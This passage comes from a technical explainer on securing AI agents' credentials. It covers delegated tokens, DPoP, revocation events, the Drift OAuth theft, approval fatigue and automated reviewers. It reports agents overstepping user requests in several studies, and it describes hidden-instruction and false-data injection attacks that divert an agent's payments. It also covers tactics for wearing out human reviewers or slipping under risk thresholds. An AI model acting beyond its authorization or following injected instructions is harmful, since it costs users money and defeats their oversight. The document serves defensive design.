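          "sender": {
            "constraint_type": "exact",
            "value": "accounts@alder.example"
          }
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The token lasts 600 seconds. `del_depth` shows that it is one step away from the original, and `par_hash` ties it to the main agent's token. Another field, omitted here, contains the helper's public key. The mail provider receives the whole chain of tokens and checks that each token permits no more than the one before it.

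The limit on `sender` applies to an argument of the call. If a separate `read_message` tool accepted only a message number, the same rule couldn't restrict it to Alder's emails. The main agent would have to list the permitted message numbers, or the provider would have to offer a tool that takes the sender as an argument.

Neil Madden (2026), who has given talks on macaroons, asked on the OAuth working group's mailing list why the design didn't simply use them. He pointed out that the parent tokens remain valid and are sent with the chain. A helper given a macaroon never receives the earlier signatures. Niyikiza (2026) replied that services in other organisations must be able to check the tokens without a shared secret. The helper can't use a parent token because it lacks the main agent's private key. Niyikiza conceded that anyone who stole that key could use the main agent's full permission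 until the token expired or someone revoked it.

*Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) proposes a similar chain of JWTs, which Asor intends to converge with Niyikiza's draft. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in an HTTP header and requires the service to check every link. Checking only the last link would be unsafe. For example, a user might allow €240, one agent might raise the limit to €2,400, and the next might lower it to €1,000. The last step would look like a narrowing, even though €1,000 is more than the user allowed.

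These drafts are individual proposals. Niyikiza's draft, which expires on 17 December 2026, has a reference implementation, but formal verification of its rules for comparing permissions was still in progress as of the June version.

### Agreeing on limits, revoking tokens and remembering to narrow them

A caveat such as `sender = accounts@alder.example` is useful only if the mail provider can interpret it. In *Example of token attenuation*, a Fly.io customer who wanted a token that could only list and create website certificates had to ask other users what to write. Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. He also shows a partial remedy, which is to make the OAuth access token itself a macaroon. Its caveats use standard JWT fields for scope, recipient and expiry, but none of these fields identifies an email's sender.

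Biscuit standardises the language, but the mail provider still chooses the names, such as whether to call a fact `sender` or `from`. Niyikiza's draft goes further by defining types of limit, such as `exact`, `range` and `one_of`, with rules for when one limit is narrower than another. A service must refuse a request if it doesn't recognise a limit's type. This is safe, but it means the main agent can't invent a restriction and expect it to work at an unfamiliar service. The service's developers still have to name the tools and their arguments.

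The need to revoke access weakens the case for tokens that work without a central server. A mail provider that wants to cancel the helper's access early has to tell every service that checks the token. Fly.io does this by publishing a feed of revoked identifiers, and its servers discard their stored results if they lose contact with the central service for too long. CAPMAS contacts its central server before every protected action, so only the narrowing happens offline. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and recommends short lifetimes. The user may reasonably accept the risk of not being able to cancel a ten-minute token that can only read Alder's mail. A token that can make payments needs a lookup anyway, to prevent repeat payments.

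The main agent also has to narrow the token before passing it on. Most of Fly.io's customers didn't do this, and a language model might likewise forward its full macaroon because that is the easiest way to finish the task. CAPMAS requires each agent to list the permissions it passes on, and the central server refuses the request if the list is missing. However, an agent can still pass this check by listing every permission it has.

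Veski and colleagues suggest that program code outside the agent could record who sent each token and who received it. A developer could use the same code to add the restrictions. For the Alder task, the code could attach the sender and the ten-minute limit whenever the main agent starts an invoice helper, and take Alder's address from the user's contacts instead of the invoice. The developer would have to write such a rule for each kind of helper, which is harder when the main agent decides what help it needs.

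## Limiting how long a token works and who can use it

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy business data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored them to connect Drift to customers' accounts at other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records.

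Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the security firm Mandiant's finding that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June and downloaded source code. The attacker then reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker exported Salesforce data from about 8 August to at least 18 August and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August the attacker also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

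One victim, Cloudflare (2025), published a log of the attack. The attacker first logged in on the evening of 12 August and returned several times to see what data there was. At 11:11:56 on 17 August, four and a half days after first logging in, they started to export the text of customer support cases, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted into their messages. Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August, six days after the export.

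These reports describe ordinary theft, not prompt injection, and such theft could happen to any company that stores tokens for its users' agents. A designer can limit the damage by making tokens expire sooner, tying them to a cryptographic key, and cutting off access when something goes wrong.

### Short-lived tokens

A thief who copies an access token at a random moment finds, on average, half of its lifetime left:

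| Lifetime | Average time left for the thief | Exports of Cloudflare's length in one full lifetime | Tokens needed to stay connected for two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1 | 576 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 17 | 48 |
| 90 days | 45 days | About 38,500 | 1 |

A five-minute token lifetime would have interrupted the days of preparation at Cloudflare, but a new five-minute token would have lasted long enough for the export. Five minutes is also long enough to send €240, since a payment takes only seconds.

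A short lifetime also makes the authorization server apply its policies more often. With five-minute tokens, it can detect within five minutes that the user has withdrawn consent.

Refresh tokens let a long task continue without the user, and fewer systems can leak them because resource servers never see them. But a thief who gets a usable refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, however short-lived each one is. Shortening the lifetime of access tokens therefore makes refresh tokens the more valuable target, and a company like Salesloft holds one for each connected customer.

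A refresh token issued to a client on a company's server should be useless without the client's own credentials, because OAuth requires such clients to authenticate when they renew. However, an intruder in the company's systems may find both the token and the credentials. Software on a user's laptop usually can't keep credentials secret. For these clients, OAuth 2.1 requires the authorization server either to tie the refresh token to a key or to replace it at every use. If a thief uses a replaceable token first, the genuine client's next renewal presents the old token, which no longer works, and the authorization server can then cancel the new one. But if the agent is idle all weekend, the server may not detect the theft until Monday.

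### Tying a token to a key

A sender-constrained token works only for the holder of a particular private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define the most accessible method, published as RFC 9449:

1. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it asks for a token, it attaches a proof, which is a small JWT that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
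3. The authorization server checks the proof and puts a hash of the public key in the access token.
4. The client signs a new proof for every request it makes with the token.
5. The resource server checks the proof's signature and compares its key with the hash in the token.

For the Alder payment, the body of the proof might read:

```json
{
  "jti": "proof-3c91",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.bank.example/payments",
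  "iat": 1796468520,
  "ath": "p7Rk2v..."
}
```

`htm` and `htu` are the request's method and address, `iat` is the time, and `ath` is a hash of the access token. A thief who has only the token cannot produce a proof, but one who has also copied a proof can try to reuse it at the same address. Servers should therefore accept a proof for only seconds or minutes, and can store each `jti` value to refuse a second use. As with transaction tokens, this record is hard to keep when several servers handle the requests.

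The proof doesn't cover the amount or the payee. Fett and colleagues left the request body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. An attacker who controlled the bank's gateway, where that connection ends, could change €240 to €2,400 and the proof would still be valid.

Someone who controls the client can also sign proofs in advance. In Fett and colleagues' example, a bank employee creates future-dated proofs on an office computer and uses them later on another machine, where the bank cannot audit their use. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the server.

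An older service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token, so the key gives no protection. A developer can test for this by sending a DPoP token without a proof, which the service should refuse. If services can't check proofs yet, the authorization server can still bind just the refresh token to the client's key. This protects the more valuable credential without changing the resource servers.

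**Mutual TLS**, defined in RFC 8705, ties a token to a client through the encrypted connection. The client presents a certificate, as the server does on any secure website, and the authorization server puts the hash of the client's certificate in the token. Fett and colleagues say such methods protect better against altered and repeated messages. But browsers handle client certificates awkwardly, and a gateway that ends the encrypted connection has to pass the certificate's details to the services behind it. Mutual TLS suits an agent provider's servers better than an app on a laptop.

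*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third approach, which uses an existing standard for signing web requests. The client signs the HTTP method, the full address and the access token, and should also sign a hash of the body if there is one. The signature also includes the time, which should be within about 30 seconds of the current time, and a random value that the server accepts only once.

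| | DPoP | Mutual TLS | HTTP Message Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for the amount | Only from the encrypted connection | Only from the encrypted connection | The client's signature, if it covers the body |
| Part of the address covered | Everything before the query | The whole request, while it is in transit | All of it |
| Best suited to | Apps on a user's device | Company servers | Requests that pass through gateways |
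| Status | Standard since 2023 | Standard since 2020 | Individual proposal |

If the client signed the body, the bank's payment service could check that the client itself had ordered €240, even if the order had passed through a compromised gateway. The draft only recommends signing the body, so the bank should require it for payments.

The OAuth working group has considered this idea for years. In the discussion after an October 2021 call to adopt it, Justin Richer argued that the group should define one way to combine HTTP signatures with OAuth, or each system would keep its own. The group devoted a meeting to the proposal on 14 September 2026, which Flanagan describes as part of a wider look at how much proof should accompany an OAuth request. The July version, by Richer and colleagues, is still an individual draft, and its editors have not yet written guidance on when to choose it over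 DPoP or mutual TLS. Adding another method would give banks stronger evidence but make it more likely that an agent and an unfamiliar bank support different methods.

Other proposals address gaps around DPoP. In *Cal for adoption*, Shekh-Yusef (2026) asked the group on 3 December whether to adopt a draft that would let an authorization server announce that it requires DPoP, with replies due by 17 December. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) extends key-binding to connections that don't use HTTP, including some MCP connections.

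Tying the tokens to private keys might not have stopped the Drift theft. If Salesloft had kept the keys in the same database as the tokens, the attacker could have taken both. If the keys had been in a hardware module that never releases them, the copied tokens would have been useless elsewhere. The attacker could still have gotten signatures from the module while they could run code in Drift's systems, but not after Salesloft shut them out.

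Services could also have refused the attacker's requests with a cruder check, by accepting Drift's tokens only from a published list of internet addresses. According to Clari/Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic came only from those addresses, whereas the attacker used rented cloud servers and the anonymity network Tor. This check works for a provider with fixed servers, but not for an agent on a laptop that moves between networks.

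### Cutting off access early

Binding tokens to a key doesn't help if a thief takes the laptop that holds the agent, its tokens and its key. The user then needs every service to refuse the agent without waiting for its tokens to expire.

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one organisation to tell another about such an event. The sender, called a transmitter, delivers a signed JWT called a security event token. The two sides agree in advance on the kinds of event, the users concerned and the method of delivery (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines eight types of event, such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets security rules. A companion specification covers changes to accounts (Help Net Security, *OpenID Foundation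 sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*). The OpenID Foundation's members approved all three specifications in 2025, with 111 of 433 members voting, according to its secretary, Marie Jordan.

Suppose the user runs a small firm with its own login service, which the bank accepts. A thief takes the laptop at 11:00, when the agent has a `payments:write` token that is valid until noon. The user reports the theft at 11:04, and the login service creates this event, shown with a shortened event name:

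```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "jti": "event-9027",
  "iat": 1796468640,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
    "sub": "user-4821"
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796468640,
      "reason_admin": {"en": "Laptop reported stolen"}
    }
  }
}
```

The rest takes seconds if the bank has set up its side properly:

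1. The login service pushes the event to the bank. If the bank collects events by polling instead, the event waits until the next enquiry.
2. The bank checks the signature, the sender and the intended recipient.
3. It finds the user's account, cancels the agent's refresh token, and records that access tokens issued to this user before 11:04 no longer work.
4. At 11:05 the thief makes the agent order a payment. The token's signature and expiry time are still valid, but the payment service finds the new record and refuses with the error `invalid_token`.
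5. The client tries to renew, and the authorization server answers `invalid_grant`.

Without the event, the thief could have used the access token for another 55 minutes and then renewed it. As step 4 shows, early revocation also requires an extra check for each request. A payment service that checks only the signature and expiry time would still pay when given a revoked token, so it must also consult a record of revocations or ask the authorization server whether the token is still active. CAEP reports what happened, and the bank decides how to respond.

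An event helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. The attacker had finished at Cloudflare three days before Salesloft revoked the tokens, so instant delivery on 20 August would not have stopped the attack, although Cloudflare could have learned sooner what to look for. Events about single users are also a poor fit for breaches of this size. *WG Meeting* (2026), notes from the Shared Signals group's February discussion, records a question about how a transmitter could sign out a whole organisation at once.

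After the Drift theft, Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its client keys. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it. This is a good reason for an agent's provider to prefer OAuth even when an API key would be quicker to set up.

CAEP leaves many details open, so two correct implementations may fail to work together. An interoperability profile narrows the choices. Tulshibagwale and Deshpande (2024) organised an early draft of *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* around ways to protect logged-in sessions. According to DeCock, the 2026 version specifies which stream operations both sides must support, how they deliver events, and which signature method and OAuth scopes they use.

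Members were due to vote on the profile from 26 September to 10 October 2026, but the vote did not go ahead. OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) explains that reviewers' comments called for changes, so on 15 September the working group decided to revise the text and repeat the reviews. The two reviews take 15 and 60 days, and voting then takes 14 days. If the first review began on 5 December, the vote would end in March 2027.

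### When the agent itself is hijacked

These controls all guard against the wrong party using a token. A hijacked agent uses its own token, and its client signs the proof for a false €2,400 order with its own key, as it does for every request. No service sends an event, because nobody has noticed the hijacking yet.

Keeping the private key away from the language model is worthwhile because an agent that can read the key could be tricked into sending it to an attacker. But the code that holds the key will sign any payment order the agent gives it unless it also checks the order. Only a limit on the payment itself, such as an approved amount and account, stops a false payment.

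Revocation can end a hijacking once somebody detects it. If the bank's fraud system flags the €2,400 order, the bank can refuse it and cancel the agent's other tokens before the agent tries a smaller amount.

### A task that lasts two days

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday the user tells the agent to watch for Alder's invoice until Wednesday morning, and to pay it if it matches the quote. The agent needs to read mail throughout, but it needs to pay only once. A designer could issue these credentials:

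| Purpose | Credential | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Read the folder with Alder's mail | Access token, tied to the client's key | 10 minutes |
| Renew the mail token | Refresh token, tied to the same key | 48 hours, with no extension for use |
| Pay Alder | Per-action token, tied to the client's key and issued after approval | 2 minutes, with no refresh token |

The client should renew the mail token just before checking the mailbox, rather than whenever the old one expires. If it checks once an hour, it needs about 48 tokens instead of 288, and a usable token exists for only a sixth of the time. Program code, not the language model, should hold the refresh token and renew the mail token. If the server refuses to renew, the client should stop and tell the user, because repeated attempts won't restore a revoked permission.

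**Ending the task.** The agent should have a session of its own, separate from the user's browser session. Otherwise, the user could end the task on Monday night simply by logging out. The designer then has to decide which events matter:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The user cancels the task, or the agent has paid Alder | Revoke all the task's tokens |
| The user reports the device stolen | Revoke all the task's tokens and block further payments at once |
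| The user's password or login key changes | Pause until the user confirms the task |
| The device no longer meets security rules | Pause, and allow no payment |
| 48 hours pass without an invoice | Let the refresh token expire and report back |

The client should also revoke helper agents' tokens, or make them so short-lived that they expire before they can do much harm. Inside the bank, a transaction token may keep working for a few minutes after the access token it came from stops being valid.

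A token may be revoked while a payment is in progress, so the client should give the payment order a unique number and save that number before sending the order. If the client learns of the revocation before it sends the order, it discards the order and no payment is made. If the bank has already confirmed the payment, revoking the token doesn't return the money, and the user has to ask the bank to recall it.

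An order that the client has sent but the bank hasn't answered is awkward to handle. The agent no longer has a token to check the order's status, and if it retries under a new permission, Alder could receive €480. The client should mark the payment as "unknown" and leave the user to check the banking app. If the user later authorizes the agent again, the agent should look up the old order number before placing another order.

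A task with several purchases is harder to stop cleanly, because an agent that has booked a flight but not the hotel may leave its user with a useless ticket. The airline could revoke the agent's permission to buy but still let it check and cancel that one booking. If the token was stolen, however, the thief could cancel the flight, so the airline should revoke all permissions and ask the user what to do with the ticket.

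## Deciding how often to ask the user

Step-up refusals, phone prompts and dynamic linking can stop a false payment only if the user reads the approval request and refuses it. Users will probably read a request that comes once a week, but if they get 200 a day, they may stop paying attention and approve them out of habit, which engineers call approval fatigue. Their approvals are then poor evidence of what they wanted.

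Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer.

### How users respond to prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though perhaps because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a risk.

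Many users stop seeing prompts because they turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This approach suits programming, where a developer can usually inspect and reverse a change, but a bank transfer may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

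*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the last figure is too low because it is self-reported.

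### Whether people catch dangerous actions

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

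The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that it compared them with. The decline in long sessions fits approval fatigue, but it may also occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Players of a browser game did much better. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs, in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats. However, about 34% of the commands were threats, players knew to look for them, and some players caught every threat by denying nearly every command.

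Players also missed some kinds of threat more often than others. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% of players approved `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. In the game, the log above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside address. The altered Alder invoice is similar, with a familiar name at the top and the harmful detail in the account number.

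Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions. Some of their approvals may reflect tolerance more than inattention, since 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it add $12 of travel insurance.

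People caught most unwanted actions when these made up at least a third of what they saw, but few when a session contained only one. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity caused the difference. Still, the situation of someone using a well-behaved agent is closer to that of Anthropic's testers, because nearly every request is harmless.

### What earlier warnings can teach

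Researchers found similar problems with phones and browsers. Felt and colleagues studied Android's permission screens in 2012, and Akhawe and Felt published a large field study of browser warnings in 2013. Salerno and colleagues summarise this research as showing that Android users paid limited attention to permissions and understood them poorly, that a warning's design affected how people responded, and that repeated exposure reduced attention, which psychologists call habituation.

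Users probably become habituated to agents' prompts too, since these also look alike and are nearly always harmless. Problems with comprehension may apply less directly, because an Android permission covered a type of access, such as reading contacts, whereas an agent requests approval for a specific action it has just chosen. "Pay €240 to Alder Plumbing" is easier to understand than most Android permissions. But the user also has to judge whether the action fits the task, and the agent may have written a persuasive explanation beside the request.

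Agents can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal this harm. Scopes can add up to a dangerous combination in the same way after repeated step-ups, so a better prompt would show the combined effect of the user's approvals.

### What an hour of attention buys

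Suppose an agent shows its user 200 prompts a day, and the user spends 5 seconds on each. Suppose also that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and that the user catches 60% of the harmful ones. These numbers are assumptions, although the catch rate is close to the one Yan measured.

At 5 seconds each, 200 prompts a day take the user 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. With one harmful action per 1,000 prompts, the user is asked to approve 0.2 harmful actions a day on average, and stops 60% of those, or 0.12 a day. That is 0.43 harmful actions stopped per hour of answering prompts, or one every 2.3 hours.

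Suppose the agent asks the user about only the five of its 200 actions that it ranks as riskiest, and that these five include 80% of the harmful actions. The agent carries out the other 195 without asking.

| Prompts shown | Time on each | Assumed catch rate | Attention per day | Harmful actions stopped per hour of attention | Stopped out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 5 seconds | 60% | 16 min 40 s | 0.43 | 60 |
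| 5 riskiest | 5 seconds | 60% | 25 s | 13.8 | 48 |
| 5 riskiest | 30 seconds | 90% | 2 min 30 s | 3.5 | 72 |

If the user reviews only the five highest-ranked actions instead of all 200, and reads each prompt at the same speed, they stop 32 times as many harmful actions per hour of review. But more harmful actions get through overall, because the ranking leaves a fifth of them out of the top five. The user is safer only if having fewer prompts leads them to read each one more closely. If they catch 90% of the harmful actions they are shown, the ranking must put at least two-thirds of all harmful actions in the top five to match a review of all 200.

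The result changes if the user is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and catches 13.6% of harmful actions when reviewing all 200 prompts. Reviewing just the top five, which contain 80% of the harmful actions, would take a fortieth of the time. It would give the same protection if the user caught 17% of those actions, as the testers did early in a session (80% × 17% = 13.6%).

### Sandboxes and risk tiers

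A sandbox reduces permission prompts by limiting what the agent can do. The operating system lets the agent change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers, so many commands can run without asking the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use, which would reduce 200 a day to 32.

A sandbox can't contain an action whose purpose is to change something outside it. If the agent is allowed to connect to the bank, it can send the bank a false payment order. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes failures over permitted network connections that led Anthropic to revise its designs.

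For actions outside the sandbox, a designer can rank by risk and by how easily the user can undo the result. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, lets the agent read files freely and edit those in the current project, where a developer can review the changes. Most other actions go to an automated reviewer. For the Alder agent, the tiers might be:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Treatment |
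|---|---|---|
| Read mail in the invoice folder | Nothing to undo, but the contents could leak | No prompt, and no way to send the contents elsewhere |
| Draft a reply to Alder | Yes | No prompt |
| Pay an account the user has confirmed before | Rarely | Prompt, unless the user has approved a limit |
| Pay a new account or raise a limit | Rarely | Always prompt, and show the bank's check of the payee's name |

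Few actions may need the lower two rows. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 200 actions a day would produce fewer than two prompts. But a language model classified the actions, and it may have made mistakes. Almost half of the actions also came from software engineering, so the share could be very different for a payment agent.

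People also disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less. Whatever threshold the designer sets for asking the user, an attacker who knows it can try to stay just below it, for example by splitting one large payment into small ones.

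### Plans, budgets and standing rules

The user could approve a plan once instead of approving each step, such as finding the invoice, comparing it with the quote, and paying Alder €240 if they match. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans more than with single commands. But the agent writes the plan before it opens the invoice, so the plan can't include an account number that only the invoice contains. The agent may also depart from the plan, unless the bank receives the approved payment as a permission it can enforce. A later checkpoint can help with both problems. In a study that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end.

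A budget can limit how much money the agent spends or how much of the user's attention it takes. With a spending limit, the agent pays small bills without asking, just as the exemptions in PSD2 already allow European banks to process small payments without checking with the customer. The user can then lose the whole budget without seeing a prompt.

An attention budget limits the number of prompts. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 prompts, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and still needs testing on people.

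An attacker can use up the prompt budget. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. The malicious action got past the tired reviewer 40% of the time when the system asked for approval of 88% of routine actions. When the system asked for approval of only 26% of them, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 routine actions. If the Alder agent has used its five prompts by noon, the payment should wait until the user has time to review it, rather than go through without approval.

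**Standing rules** let the user settle a type of decision in advance. Yan asked 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the number of prompts only fell from 18 to 10.9. Participants didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting rules was included. They also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than people who were asked about every action. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because a participant approved them when asked. It isn't clear from the experiment why this group approved more of them.

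Broad categories are part of the difficulty, because "never spend money" would block the plumber's bill and "always allow" would let the agent buy a lounge pass. Yan suggests that the system propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Here, that would be a rule allowing payments of up to €250 to Alder's confirmed account. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. The system should therefore not create such a rule on its own after ten quick approvals.

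Users can also write rules that are far too broad. As of June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let it run programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's automated reviewer is a language model that checks an agent's proposed actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files it has read, so neither can influence the reviewer to approve an action. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must ask the user.

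In Anthropic's experiment, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it blocked 83%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about one a day at 200 actions a day. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review, but the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

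Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar reviewer that the code editor Cursor also uses. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

A reviewer can misjudge an action if it can't see the effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" for itself. Without any reviewer, an agent caused harm in 19.7% of the paper's 682 test tasks. Five reviewers that judged only text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%. The paper's own system, which first runs each command in a sandbox and shows the reviewer what happened, reduced it to 6.7%.

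The Alder payment has the same weakness. A reviewer that sees only "pay the invoice if it matches the €240 quote" and an order for €240 has no reason to suspect the account number. Nobody can test a real transfer in a sandbox, but the bank could give the reviewer the result of its payee-name check.

### Delayed execution and undo

Yan also suggests a countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A user who is happy with the action wouldn't need to respond. A bank could hold Alder's payment for an hour and send a notification, but a user who slept through that hour would miss the chance to cancel. Frequent notifications would also become as easy to ignore as frequent prompts.

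Undo works only while the system still controls the effects of an action. Wu and colleagues tested a safeguard that showed the agent its file changes after each command and let the agent reverse them. The agent caused harm in 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than with no safeguard, because nobody can recall a password once it has been sent. Money can't be recalled either once the recipient has withdrawn it.

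### Why some prompts should stay

The user may have information that no automated reviewer has, such as whether Alder has finished the job or mentioned a new bank account. Yan's participants caught more than half of the unwanted actions, so asking is worthwhile when the loss could be €2,400. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A prompt also assigns responsibility, because it leaves a record of who approved the payment. That record is reasonable evidence if the user saw one clear request, but much weaker evidence if the approval was the 180th that day. A company could use such approvals to shift its losses onto users.

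An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer misses. For example, a small firm could occasionally send its bookkeeper a request to pay a false invoice, with the payment itself disabled. These tests also use up attention, so they should be rare. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers with the right expertise and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

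Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because doing so adds friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view, but its experiment and Yan's results on standing rules show people approving things they had reason to refuse. For the Alder task, the agent can read and compare the documents without asking, but should ask once, before it pays an account the user has never confirmed.

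## Checking that a permitted action is what the user meant

Suppose an attacker replaces the account number on Alder's invoice with that of an account opened under a similar name, and leaves the amount at €240. The agent finds that the amount matches the quote, the user approves the payment, and every signature verifies, but the money goes to the attacker.

The bank has checked that the payment matches the approval, but nobody has checked whether the approved payment would go to Alder, as the user wanted. An approved payment can differ from what the user wanted for several reasons. Hidden text may have diverted the agent from its task, for example with an instruction to pay €2,400. The user's instruction may have been ambiguous, since "matches the €240 quote" could mean only that the totals agree, or also that the invoice lists the same work. Or the agent may have followed a clear instruction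 but used a value nobody had checked, as it did with this account number.

An agent that resists hidden instructions may still be misled by false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defences. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, but attacks that gave the agent false data without changing its task succeeded in 49.1%.

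### Deriving the expected payment from the user's words

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, treats the user's task as the permission. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. It works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it. The agent sends the text to Citi and Chase.
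2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. The model sees only the task and descriptions of the available tools, so an attacker's email or web page can't influence it.
3. Ordinary code reduces the program to the call that Chase should expect and the conditions for it. Sharma and colleagues call this a natural-language slice. Citi derives its own slice in the same way.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record that pairs the value with the call that produced it.
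5. The agent orders a payment of $300 and attaches Citi's envelope.
6. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300. The amount and the recipient match, so Chase pays without asking the user.

In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance(me)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from: me, to: Citi, amount: balance / 4)
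```

If the agent orders a payment of $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The user never has to approve the $300 or check the arithmetic. With Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), someone would have had to put the $300 in the request first.

### The invoice under PAuth

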